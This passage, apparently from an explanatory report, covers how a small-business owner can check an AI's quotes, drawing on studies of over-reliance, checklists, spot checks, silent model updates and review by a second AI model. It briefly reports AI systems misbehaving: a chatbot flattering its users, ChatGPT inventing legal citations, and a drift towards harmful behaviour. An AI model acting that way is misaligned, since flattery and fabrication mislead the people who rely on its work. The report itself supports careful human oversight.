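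Making errors easier to find saves time and lets fewer errors through. Suppose the AI put the supplier's current price next to each line of the quote, and this cut κ from 4 minutes to 2. The best length for a check would fall to 5 minutes, and only 1.3 errors would escape per 160 quotes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people catch more errors when checking is easier. They asked online participants to choose the right exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions if they could see the AI's route drawn on the maze. A written list of turns, which is harder to follow, was no better than showing only the answer. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue wherever it had passed through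 a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Real tools can seldom mark their own mistakes so clearly, so the plain-route result is the better guide.

At the other extreme, some work takes almost as long to check as to do. Suppose the engineer needs 20 minutes to write a quote by hand, including an allowance for her own mistakes. With the AI, she spends 2 minutes on instructions and waiting, then the 12 minutes for checking, repairs and escaped errors, so she saves about 6. But if she could check a quote only by pricing the job again, κ might be 12 minutes. Each quote would then take her about 23 minutes with the AI, and she should write it herself. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, makes the same distinction. A tool that extracts fields from documents can be worth using even if someone reviews everything, but one that makes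 judgements may not be, because checking a judgement takes nearly as much work as making it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, October 2025) reports that, across 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Lijo points out that if experts reviewed everything, even a perfect AI that answered instantly could make the work only 3.7 times as fast. The estimates for real models were much lower, because they assumed that an expert would redo the whole task whenever the AI's version was not better than a human's. OpenAI's GPT-5 would make experts 1.12 times as fast, while the older GPT-4o, whose work was better only an eighth of the time, would make them slower than working alone.

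Newer models presumably need fewer repairs, but the gain still seems modest when people check the work. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) found that experts who used 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude on the same tasks took about 23% less time on average than experts without AI. That figure includes the time spent on prompting, review and correction. Neither study fully settles the question for an owner. In the newer one, different people did the tasks with and without AI, and the older one left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

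### What the owner has to guess

The engineer does not know q, κ or c. She can estimate q by thoroughly inspecting a sample of quotes, and κ by noting how long she takes to find the mistakes, although the ones she never finds will make κ look too small. If she tires of similar quotes over an evening, as the software testers seem to have tired of approval prompts, κ may also rise. She can estimate c from what past mistakes cost her.

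Rough guesses are good enough for many decisions because the best checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate and of the saving from catching an error. If the owner assumes half the true value of either, she will check each quote for 2.8 minutes less than she should, for a net loss of only 1.2 minutes per quote. A wrong guess matters more if it leads her to stop checking a task where errors are serious.

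Real searches may also follow a different curve. If a quote has ten prices and she compares each with the supplier's list, she will have found any wrong price by the tenth comparison. Each comparison is as useful as the one before, so she should do all of them or none. Checking all ten is worth doing if it takes less than q × (c − R) minutes, which is 24 minutes for her quotes.

Lijo's formula for the best checking time fails for curves like this, but the warning about over-trust still holds. Whatever the curve, someone who overrates the tool will check for no longer than she should and let through at least as many errors as she would if she rated it accurately. Lijo's experiment used AI reviewers, so evidence about people has to come from other studies.

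### When looking longer does not help

The formulas assume that people check harder when more is at stake and that checking harder finds more errors. The first assumption has reasonable support. In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check AI answers. In an experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

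Higher stakes do not undo the harm from bad advice, however. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure visual details in films, which the AI in the study almost always got wrong. In one experiment, participants who could consult the AI got 10% of the questions right with nothing at stake, and 17% when they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Those with money at stake consulted the AI slightly less often. People who had the same stakes but no AI got 33% right.

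*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a larger improvement on reasoning puzzles. Participants who consulted a chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers under ordinary conditions, and 42% when they were paid for accuracy and told after each puzzle whether they had been right. Because the money and the feedback came together, their effects can't be separated, and owners rarely get such feedback.

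Shaw and Nave also varied the time available, which the planted-error experiments described earlier did not. Half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit reduced overall accuracy, but participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72%) as without it (75%). For these puzzles, at least, haste was not the main reason people accepted bad advice.

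Extra time may do little for people who lack the skill to use it. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) had 52 online participants diagnose an invented disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, with an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The high-stakes group expected a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer over the AI-assisted cases than the low-stakes group but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a case were more likely to stick to a correct first answer, but this was not true of the high-stakes group. The sample is small, and Johnson did not set how long people spent on each case, so those times may partly reflect how hard they found the pictures.

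A much larger experiment without AI suggests that a lack of skill can limit how much extra effort helps. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered some of 1,236 students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to reasoning problems. These students spent about 40% longer on the problems than students offered ordinary laboratory pay, but did clearly better on only one of six types of task.

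For the engineer, this means that some errors have no useful κ, because she would never find them by reading. For an error like the customer's lunch in her expense sheet, the best rereading time is zero. Suppose she could recognise only half of the errors in some kind of document. With the same costs and a 10% error rate, at least 5% of those documents would go out with a mistake however long she looked. The best checking time would also fall from 7 minutes to a little over 4, because each minute of reading would be less likely to reveal an error.

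### Mistakes that other people pay for

An owner who does this arithmetic honestly can still check too little, because she may count only her own losses. Lijo notes that the loss from an error that gets through often falls on someone else. If the AI quotes £200 too much and the customer accepts, the customer loses that money to the engineer and may never find out.

Suppose an escaped error wastes 246 minutes and, averaged over all her faulty quotes, she loses 86 of those minutes and her customers lose the rest. If she counted only her own share, she would calculate that the best check takes about 3 minutes. Three times as many errors would escape as with the 7-minute check, just as if she had assumed the AI's error rate was a third of its true value. But here she would have the error rate right, so better information about the AI would not lead her to check for longer.

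Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, study a similar conflict inside institutions, where a worker who bears only part of the loss may verify less than the institution wants. An institution can reduce the problem by rewarding verification, but a sole trader has no employer to reward her. Refunds and complaints pass some of the losses back to her, although customers who never notice a mistake don't complain. She therefore has to include their losses in c herself, most of all when a mistake could injure someone.

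## Do checklists and forced pauses catch more errors?

Rereading a draft for longer does little to reveal an error that the reader isn't looking for. A checklist might do more, because the heating engineer doesn't have to remember at nine in the evening that a yellow flame calls for a warning. It also directs her attention to errors that are easy to miss, such as last year's boiler price in a well-written quote. And it can get her to do checks she would otherwise skip, such as opening the merchant's price list.

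The best evidence on whether any of this works comes from medicine, where people use checklists in teams.

### Surgical checklists

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients from before the change with 3,955 from after it and found that deaths fell by almost half.

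Hospitals in Ontario then adopted similar checklists as the province prepared to publish how often each hospital used them. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 of these hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
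|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario study was large enough that chance can't explain the difference. Its margin of error includes a fall in deaths of about a fifth, but nothing close to a half.

Perhaps Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but they measured it themselves, and the province did not require team training. In the 2009 study, local teams trained the staff and the lead researchers visited every site. Even so, the share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%.

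Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for just 39% of operations. The odds of death fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed. A team may well abandon the checklist when a patient is already dying, and Urbach and colleagues think such selection explains much of the pattern, so the result doesn't prove that thorough use saves lives.

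The other possibility is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching. Deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in its four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the most like Ontario's, but that change could be due to chance.

Researchers from both studies debated the evidence in 2019 in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Urbach and Justin Dimick pointed out that the only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande replied that the Ontario study measured results too soon and included many minor operations that almost nobody dies from. They preferred the evidence from Scotland, where a national programme gave hospitals careful support. Surgical deaths there fell by 36.6%, according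 to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. Haynes and Gawande conceded that under England's mandate, which came without such support, hospitals completed the paperwork very well but used the checklist inconsistently.

A checklist alone therefore probably achieves much less than one with training and support, and a sole trader will usually have only the list. The surgical list also works partly by getting people to talk. Its items include introducing everyone by name and asking the nurses for their concerns, which the engineer can't do alone in her van. Other items would work for one person, such as counting the sponges or confirming that the right patient's scans are on display, because they check the work against something other than memory.

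### Second looks that start from the first answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 ml, yes?"

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these. Nurses carried out a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for 1.0% (36 doses). The required checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each and made no significant difference to errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid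 more attention to checks they had chosen, or the doses they picked may have differed in other ways.

The study is good evidence that priming can make a check ineffective, but a sample of 36 is too small to establish that independent checks work. Other research doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one, and only three of the studies reported whether the checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, which still favours using independent double checks judiciously.

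Nurses have understandable reasons for treating double-checks as a formality. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a nurse explains why repeating a check on an unchanged dose seems pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The engineer could easily think the same when checking her twentieth boiler quote of the week.

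When she reads the AI's quote and asks whether it looks right, she is doing a primed check. Even without a colleague, she can make the check more independent by deciding what the job should cost before she opens the draft.

### Answering before the AI does

Software can make people think before they go on, for instance by hiding the AI's suggestion until they have given their own answer. This kind of design feature is called a cognitive forcing function. The idea came from medicine and aviation, and in 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested it on people receiving AI advice. Forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

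Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did especially badly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. People can also miss many errors even when they answer before seeing the AI's answer. The reviewers of educational videos described earlier scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's scores, and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

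Ghosh and colleagues ran their own experiment, which is closer to office work. They gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to imagine what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. The control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft.

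Participants who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that design. They overlooked significantly fewer than participants given the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than those who clicked "Proceed". After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower among those who looked for assumptions than in the control group. The results are inconsistent, so there is no good reason to expect either question to catch more errors than no question at all.

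The timing of the questions may be partly to blame. They appeared after participants had read the draft and judged how ready it was, so the second look started from the first answer. The questions also had no right or wrong answers, and nobody had to compare the draft with the source document. The groups reported similar workloads, so annoyance was not the problem. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although those who received it missed the most errors.

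### Warnings and lessons

A warning takes less of the user's time than a forced pause. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. They found that people disliked general notices that AI can make mistakes and responded better to instructions to check the results. The survey measured what people liked, but not whether either kind of message led them to catch more errors.

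Warnings may not change what people do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that flattered its users. Detailed labels about the flattery changed people's opinion of the chatbot, but its advice swayed them as much as before. A warning about factual errors, such as a wrong boiler price, might work better because flattery is a different problem.

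Giving readers sources to check looks more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI provided sources.

An owner might also hope to catch more mistakes by learning how her AI works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested this in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with the assistant, which put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

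The group with the fuller explanation found the assistant easier to use but wrote letters with more mistakes, a moderate difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In an exploratory analysis, Rismani and colleagues found that this group also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

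This result needs to be replicated before anyone takes it as a reason to avoid learning about AI. The opposite happened in a pilot with eight people, where faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted after the fuller explanation and 22% after the basic one. In the main study, fewer people in the fuller-explanation group were native English speakers (42% against 67%), although this did not appear to explain the result. The video taught people how the assistant worked but not how to find its mistakes, so a lesson on typical errors might have worked better. Interviews showed that everyone had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so knowing that a tool makes mistakes evidently does not ensure that a person will fix each one.

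None of these trials included sole traders, who have more to lose from a mistake than the participants did but less time to check for one.

### Assurances and acts

A checklist item can require an assurance, such as "I have checked the facts", or an act with a visible result, such as finding the relevant sentence in each cited source and writing down its page number. A tired person can quickly and sincerely give an assurance without having checked, but would find it harder to write down a page number without having looked for the sentence.

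The trials did not compare the two kinds of item directly, but the distinction fits the medical evidence. Ontario's compliance figures and the nurses' signatures recorded that a check had taken place but gave little indication of how well it was done, whereas a sponge count produces a number that is either right or wrong.

Courts have mostly asked lawyers for assurances. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. His order specified a check, but the court received only the certificate. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that disclosing AI use to an institution does not reduce its need to review submissions if it can't verify the disclosures. A certificate may still make some lawyers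 more careful because they could be punished for a false one, but an owner who ticks a box for herself doesn't have that incentive.

A court can instead demand the result of the check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an early and notorious case of invented citations, a New York judge ordered the lawyers to file copies of the decisions they had cited. They filed text that ChatGPT had made up. The copies gave the judge something to examine, but the case also shows why evidence of a check must come from a source the AI did not write.

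### A checklist for boiler quotes

Dynamic Business advises small firms to verify every number, name and claim against a real source. That is sensible, but a hurried owner will find it easier to follow if the checklist names each source. The list below does this for the heating engineer's quotes. Nobody has tested it, and the times are estimates that she should replace with her own.

| What she does | Seconds | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
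|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening the draft, looks at her photos of the job and writes down the boiler model and a rough total | 45 | Wrong boiler, including one she mistyped in her notes; a badly wrong total | Small price errors; anything she misjudged on site |
| Opens the merchant's current price list and writes the boiler's price on the quote | 60 | Last year's price | Wrong prices for parts she does not look up |
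| Adds up the lines and writes down the total | 30 | A sum that is wrong on the page | A wrong or missing line |
| Rereads the customer's message and marks where the draft answers each request or sign of danger | 60 | Omissions, such as a forgotten thermostat or gas warning | Needs and dangers that the customer did not mention |
| Finds each cited rule or warranty term in the manual and notes the page | 45 | An invented or misquoted clause | A rule that applies but that the draft leaves out |

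For the first item, she has to write down her own figure before she sees the AI's total, or the figure won't be independent. For the other items, having to write down a price or page number makes the work harder to skip than ticking a box would.

The list takes four minutes a quote, or 80 minutes a week for 20. She now spends six minutes on each quote, so she would still have two minutes to read it through, which is her main chance of noticing a problem that is not on the list. She would still miss some errors, for example if the AI uses the wrong VAT rate and she does not know the right one.

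If catching an error saves her 240 minutes, as assumed earlier, the list saves at least as much time as it takes if it catches one error in every 60 quotes. About six of those 60 would contain an error, so she would have to catch only one of the six. By the same arithmetic, a one-minute item is worth keeping if it catches an error she would otherwise miss in at least one of every 240 quotes, which is about 12 weeks' work. She shouldn't drop an item because it catches nothing in one 12-week period, since an item that saves only as much time as it takes would catch nothing in more than a third of such periods. She should keep the search for signs of danger however rarely it finds one.

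Dynamic Business also suggests recording the mistakes that checks catch. If she keeps finding last year's boiler prices when she checks quotes against the price list, she would do better to give the AI the current list than to correct its quotes one at a time.

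## What can checking a sample show?

The checklist takes the heating engineer 80 minutes a week if she uses it on all 20 quotes. She could save much of that time with a spot check, fully inspecting a few quotes chosen at random and sending the rest unread. A spot check is bad at catching errors, because it can catch them only in the quotes she opens, but it is considerably better at measuring how often the AI gets quotes wrong.

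### Catching errors and counting them

Suppose she inspects five of the 20 quotes each week and never misses a mistake in the ones she opens. If one of the 20 is bad, she has a 5 in 20 chance of picking it, or 25%. If three are bad, the chance that all five of her picks are good is:

17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 = 0.40

She therefore finds at least one of the three bad quotes about 60% of the time, but the others usually still go out. On average she catches only a quarter of the errors, however many there are.

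She would do better to read every quote briefly than to inspect five fully. If a full inspection takes 24 minutes, five a week take two hours, the same as reading all 20 quotes for six minutes each. Under the earlier assumptions about how long errors take to find, the six-minute readings catch 78% of errors, about three times as many as the inspections.

The inspections are more useful for estimating the error rate. After 12 weeks she has inspected 60 quotes. If six were bad, her best estimate of the error rate is 10%, and the true rate is probably between about 4% and 20%. Even the low end of that range is well above 1.7%, the break-even rate below which checking her quotes costs more than it saves, so she should keep reading them all.

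She can also inspect quotes she has already approved. Any mistake she finds got past her usual check, so she can estimate how many errors she misses without relying on customers to complain.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose instead that all 60 quotes were correct. The AI may still make mistakes, and the engineer needs to know how often it could make them and still get all 60 right.

If the error rate is q, a randomly chosen quote is correct with probability 1 − q. If errors in different quotes are independent, n quotes are all correct with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

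(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so:

q ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 60 clean quotes, 3/60 is 5%, so twelve weeks without an error show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 5%, or one bad quote a week. The "95%" means that if the rate were 5% or higher, a run this clean would occur at most about one time in 20.

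Drug researchers use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of the 300 patients in a trial has the side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

A reviewer who misses some errors has to check more records to reach the same conclusion. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many clean records a reviewer would need to rule out a 5% rate of flaws in tests of AI agents. A reviewer who notices every flaw would need 59, one who notices 80% would need about 75, and one who notices half would need about 120. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after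 n apparently clean checks is 3/n divided by the catch rate. If the engineer catches 75% of errors, 60 apparently clean quotes show only that the error rate is below about 6.7%. If she can't recognise a mistake, such as a wrong VAT rate, her catch rate for it is zero, and however many clean checks she makes, they give her no information about how common it is.

### Tasks too rare to clear

Before the engineer stops checking a task, she needs evidence that its error rate is below the break-even rate. Lijo points out that the required number of checks, all finding no errors, is about 3 divided by that rate, and gives an example that needs 352. The table applies the exact formula to the engineer's tasks, assuming that she never misses an error. The numbers of checks per week are invented.

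| Task | Break-even error rate | Clean checks needed | Checks per week | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking reply | 5% | 59 | 10 | 6 weeks |
| Quote | 1.7% | 179 | 5 | 36 weeks |
| Boiler order | 0.5% | 598 | 1 | More than 11 years |
| Reply about a boiler fault | 0.02% or lower | About 15,000 | 2 | More than 140 years |

She could realistically get enough clean checks on the booking replies to stop checking every one. She will never get enough on the fault replies, and her supplier will have replaced the AI many times before she gets enough on the boiler orders. The more a mistake would cost, the lower the break-even rate and the more clean checks she needs. A small business often has few of the transactions in which a mistake would cost the most, so she has to keep checking every one of those.

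A good tool can also fail this test by bad luck. If the AI's true error rate for quotes were 1%, she would be right to stop checking them, but her chance of seeing 179 error-free quotes in a row would be only about one in six.

She could accept less certainty, since the 95% standard is only a convention. At 80% confidence, 96 clean quotes would be enough, which is 19 weeks' work. Checking enough boiler orders would still take more than six years.

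### Long documents with few errors

The same problem arises within a single document. A quote for a boiler swap may contain ten facts the engineer could check, while a proposal for a whole heating system may contain 80. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied what happens when a reviewer checks the same number of claims however long the document is.

Bańka and Chudziak built artificial documents from statements that a public dataset had already labelled as supported by evidence or not. Some documents were entirely sound, and the others contained a few false or unsupported claims. A simulated reviewer checked some of the claims at random and passed the document if they were all sound. For each combination of settings, Bańka and Chudziak built 1,000 documents of each kind and ran 20 random checks on each document.

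Checking five claims per document let through 22% of ten-claim documents and 88% of 80-claim documents when each contained two false claims. If half of all documents are sound before checking, a ten-claim document that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. For an 80-claim document, the chance is 53%, only slightly above the 50% chance before the check.

Extra checks helped, but slowly. Of 80-claim documents with five false claims, 82% passed three checks and 50% passed ten. Sparse errors were the main difficulty. When a fifth of the claims in every faulty document were false, an 80-claim document that passed still had a 76% chance of being sound.

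Bańka and Chudziak advise reviewers either to check more claims when the output contains more, or to limit its length. For a document that passes to have an 80% chance of being sound, a reviewer looking for two false claims must check five claims in a document of ten, and 40 in a document of 80.

The simulated reviewer never made a mistake and chose claims purely at random, so the results were bound to match the formula for random draws. They confirm the arithmetic but are weak evidence about real AI documents, in which some claims matter far more than others and one wrong assumption can make several lines wrong. The advice to shorten the document is still easy to follow. The engineer can tell the AI to leave out the paragraphs on energy efficiency that no customer asked for, which leaves fewer claims to check and fewer places for errors. She then has to make sure that it hasn't also cut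 a safety warning.

### Choosing what to check

She can also choose which quotes to check instead of picking them at random. Suppose five of her 20 weekly quotes are for large sums, new customers or unusual requests, and a quarter of those contain errors, compared with 5% of the other 15. The total is still two errors a week. On average, checking five quotes at random would catch 0.5 of them, while checking the five risky quotes would catch 1.25.

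This works only if she knows which quotes are risky. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three AI models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The models made more errors on passages with rarer words and fewer stock phrases, but choosing passages by this measure alone missed many bad translations. Scores from stronger AI models were a much better guide. To compare the methods, Metzger had to assess a sample of 3,000 passages with the help of an existing human translation.

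Targeted checks also give a misleading picture of the rest of the AI's work. If the engineer inspected only the risky quotes, she would find errors in 25% of them and might conclude that the AI was far worse than it is. Overestimating the AI is more dangerous. If it started using the wrong labour rate in routine quotes, her inspections would never show it.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), using records of American tax audits from 2006 to 2014. They simulated a tax office that could audit 600 returns a year and used the results to estimate how much tax people underreported on average.

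| How the office chose returns | Underreported tax found | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |
| Largest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| Mostly by prediction, about a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% |

The random tenth greatly improved the estimate. The difference in money found between the last two methods may be due to chance. A sole trader doesn't have the office's statistical model, which learned from every audit, so she will probably learn more slowly.

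The engineer could reasonably check four risky quotes and one chosen at random from the other 15. By the figures above, she would catch 1.05 errors a week instead of 1.25. One random check a week is too few to measure a low error rate, since even a year of checks with no errors would be consistent with a rate as high as about 6%. But if half of the routine quotes suddenly started coming out wrong, she would find out after two weeks on average. She should keep separate tallies for the two groups, because combining them would overstate the AI's error rate.

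Random checks can also miss rare kinds of work. *Between the Commits* (2026) measured errors in what AI coding assistants told their users. A random sample consisted mostly of simple factual statements, so the researchers had to draw extra examples of the rarer kinds. Two of these, explanations of how code works and diagnoses of faults, were wrong about 10% of the time. If most of the engineer's emails are about bookings, she should sample the few about boiler faults separately.

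### Inspections that change behaviour

Random inspections can improve people's work as well as measure it. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, audits some self-assessment returns at random, partly to learn what predicts errors so that it can aim its other audits better. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 returns that HMRC selected this way. More than a third of the taxpayers had underreported what they owed. Audits raised the tax people reported for at least five years afterwards, and the increase was worth 1.5 times what the audits themselves recovered. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour.

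In Denmark, the improvement came from people who had made honest mistakes. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, examined over 17,000 random audits of self-employed people. The auditors had sorted these people into deliberate evaders and those who were confused or inattentive. Over five years, the confused or inattentive group's extra payments came to 340% of the original correction, while the evaders showed little or no lasting improvement. Christiansen concludes that the audits worked as personal guidance. In a Swedish study of random audits, Angelov found that the only limited companies to improve were those that already employed an auditor. Perhaps the others had nobody who could put the lesson into practice.

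Workplace inspections can have a similar effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar, eligible ones that were not chosen. Levine (2012) told a US congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries.

All these studies measured how an inspection affected those inspected. They don't show that the possibility of an inspection made everyone else more careful, because the comparison groups faced that possibility too.

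In any case, spot checks don't deter an AI model, which has no money or reputation to lose. It will write the next 20 quotes the same way whether the engineer plans to open five of them or none. The checks guide its later work only if she updates the price list or the instructions it works from. They could still deter carelessness by a bookkeeper or subcontractor who used AI to prepare work for her, since a person can decide to check the work properly before handing it over.

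### When old checks stop counting

A clean record applies only to the model, the instructions and the kind of work that produced it. Model updates are harder to track than changes to the instructions or the kind of work.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several AI models grade how well a passage answered a search query, using the same instructions for each version. Newer versions were not consistently better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another.

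A model update can improve average performance and still break particular answers. When Google's Gemini Flash Lite moved from version 3.1 to 3.5, its overall agreement rose, but Yu and colleagues found that the new version got wrong 5.7% of the grades the old version had got right. In an example from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), an older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested several ways of predicting which answers an update would break, and none worked best across all tasks and models.

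The engineer may not hear about an update. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers and found that none of the seven with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version of its model the chatbot was using. DeepSeek's service for software developers used a single model name for ten releases in 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

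One new mistake doesn't prove that the model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but they also saw answers to identical requests pass in one run and fail in another.

The other changes are easier to notice because the engineer usually makes them herself. If she starts selling heat pumps, she can learn little about the new quotes from her record on boiler quotes. Rewording her instructions can also change the results substantially, even if the rewording looks minor. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in businesses, warns that changing the model and the instructions together carries the highest risk, so she should change one and check the results before changing the other. Prices and tax rules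 also change, and an AI that still uses the old ones will start making mistakes even if the software stays the same.

After an update, she can start by having the AI redraft the quotes for ten old jobs, if she has kept the site notes, price lists and corrected quotes. Checking the new drafts is quick because she already has the right answers. Ten correct drafts would rule out an error rate above about 26%. This test would probably reveal a collapse in quality, but if the error rate were 10%, she would still see ten correct drafts about a third of the time.

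She also has to restart the count from zero on any task she had stopped checking. For the booking replies, that means another 59 clean checks, or six weeks at ten a week. If the provider updates the model every two months, she will be checking them for most of the year.

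## Can a second AI model do the reviewing?

Every check so far takes the heating engineer's own time, and some need knowledge she doesn't have. Review by a second model seems to need neither. She pastes a draft into another AI model, or into a fresh session of the same one, and asks it to look for errors. The review takes a few minutes, usually costs pennies, and can cover both tax and boilers. It also seems to provide an independent reader, which someone who works alone can't otherwise get. There is some reason to hope it can work, since Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands that the human testers had approved.

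We lack good figures on how many sole traders use a second AI model to check the first. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey by the research company GWI, which found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. In the same survey, 56% of the business leaders said they had relied on AI for a major decision and later discovered that what it told them was inaccurate or misleading. But business leaders often have staff who could check for them, so the survey may not reflect what sole traders do.

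People who use AI for their own legal problems are more like an owner doing her own tax return. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts of this on Reddit. A minority of the writers compared answers from several models before acting. Most did not mention any checking, though some may have done it.

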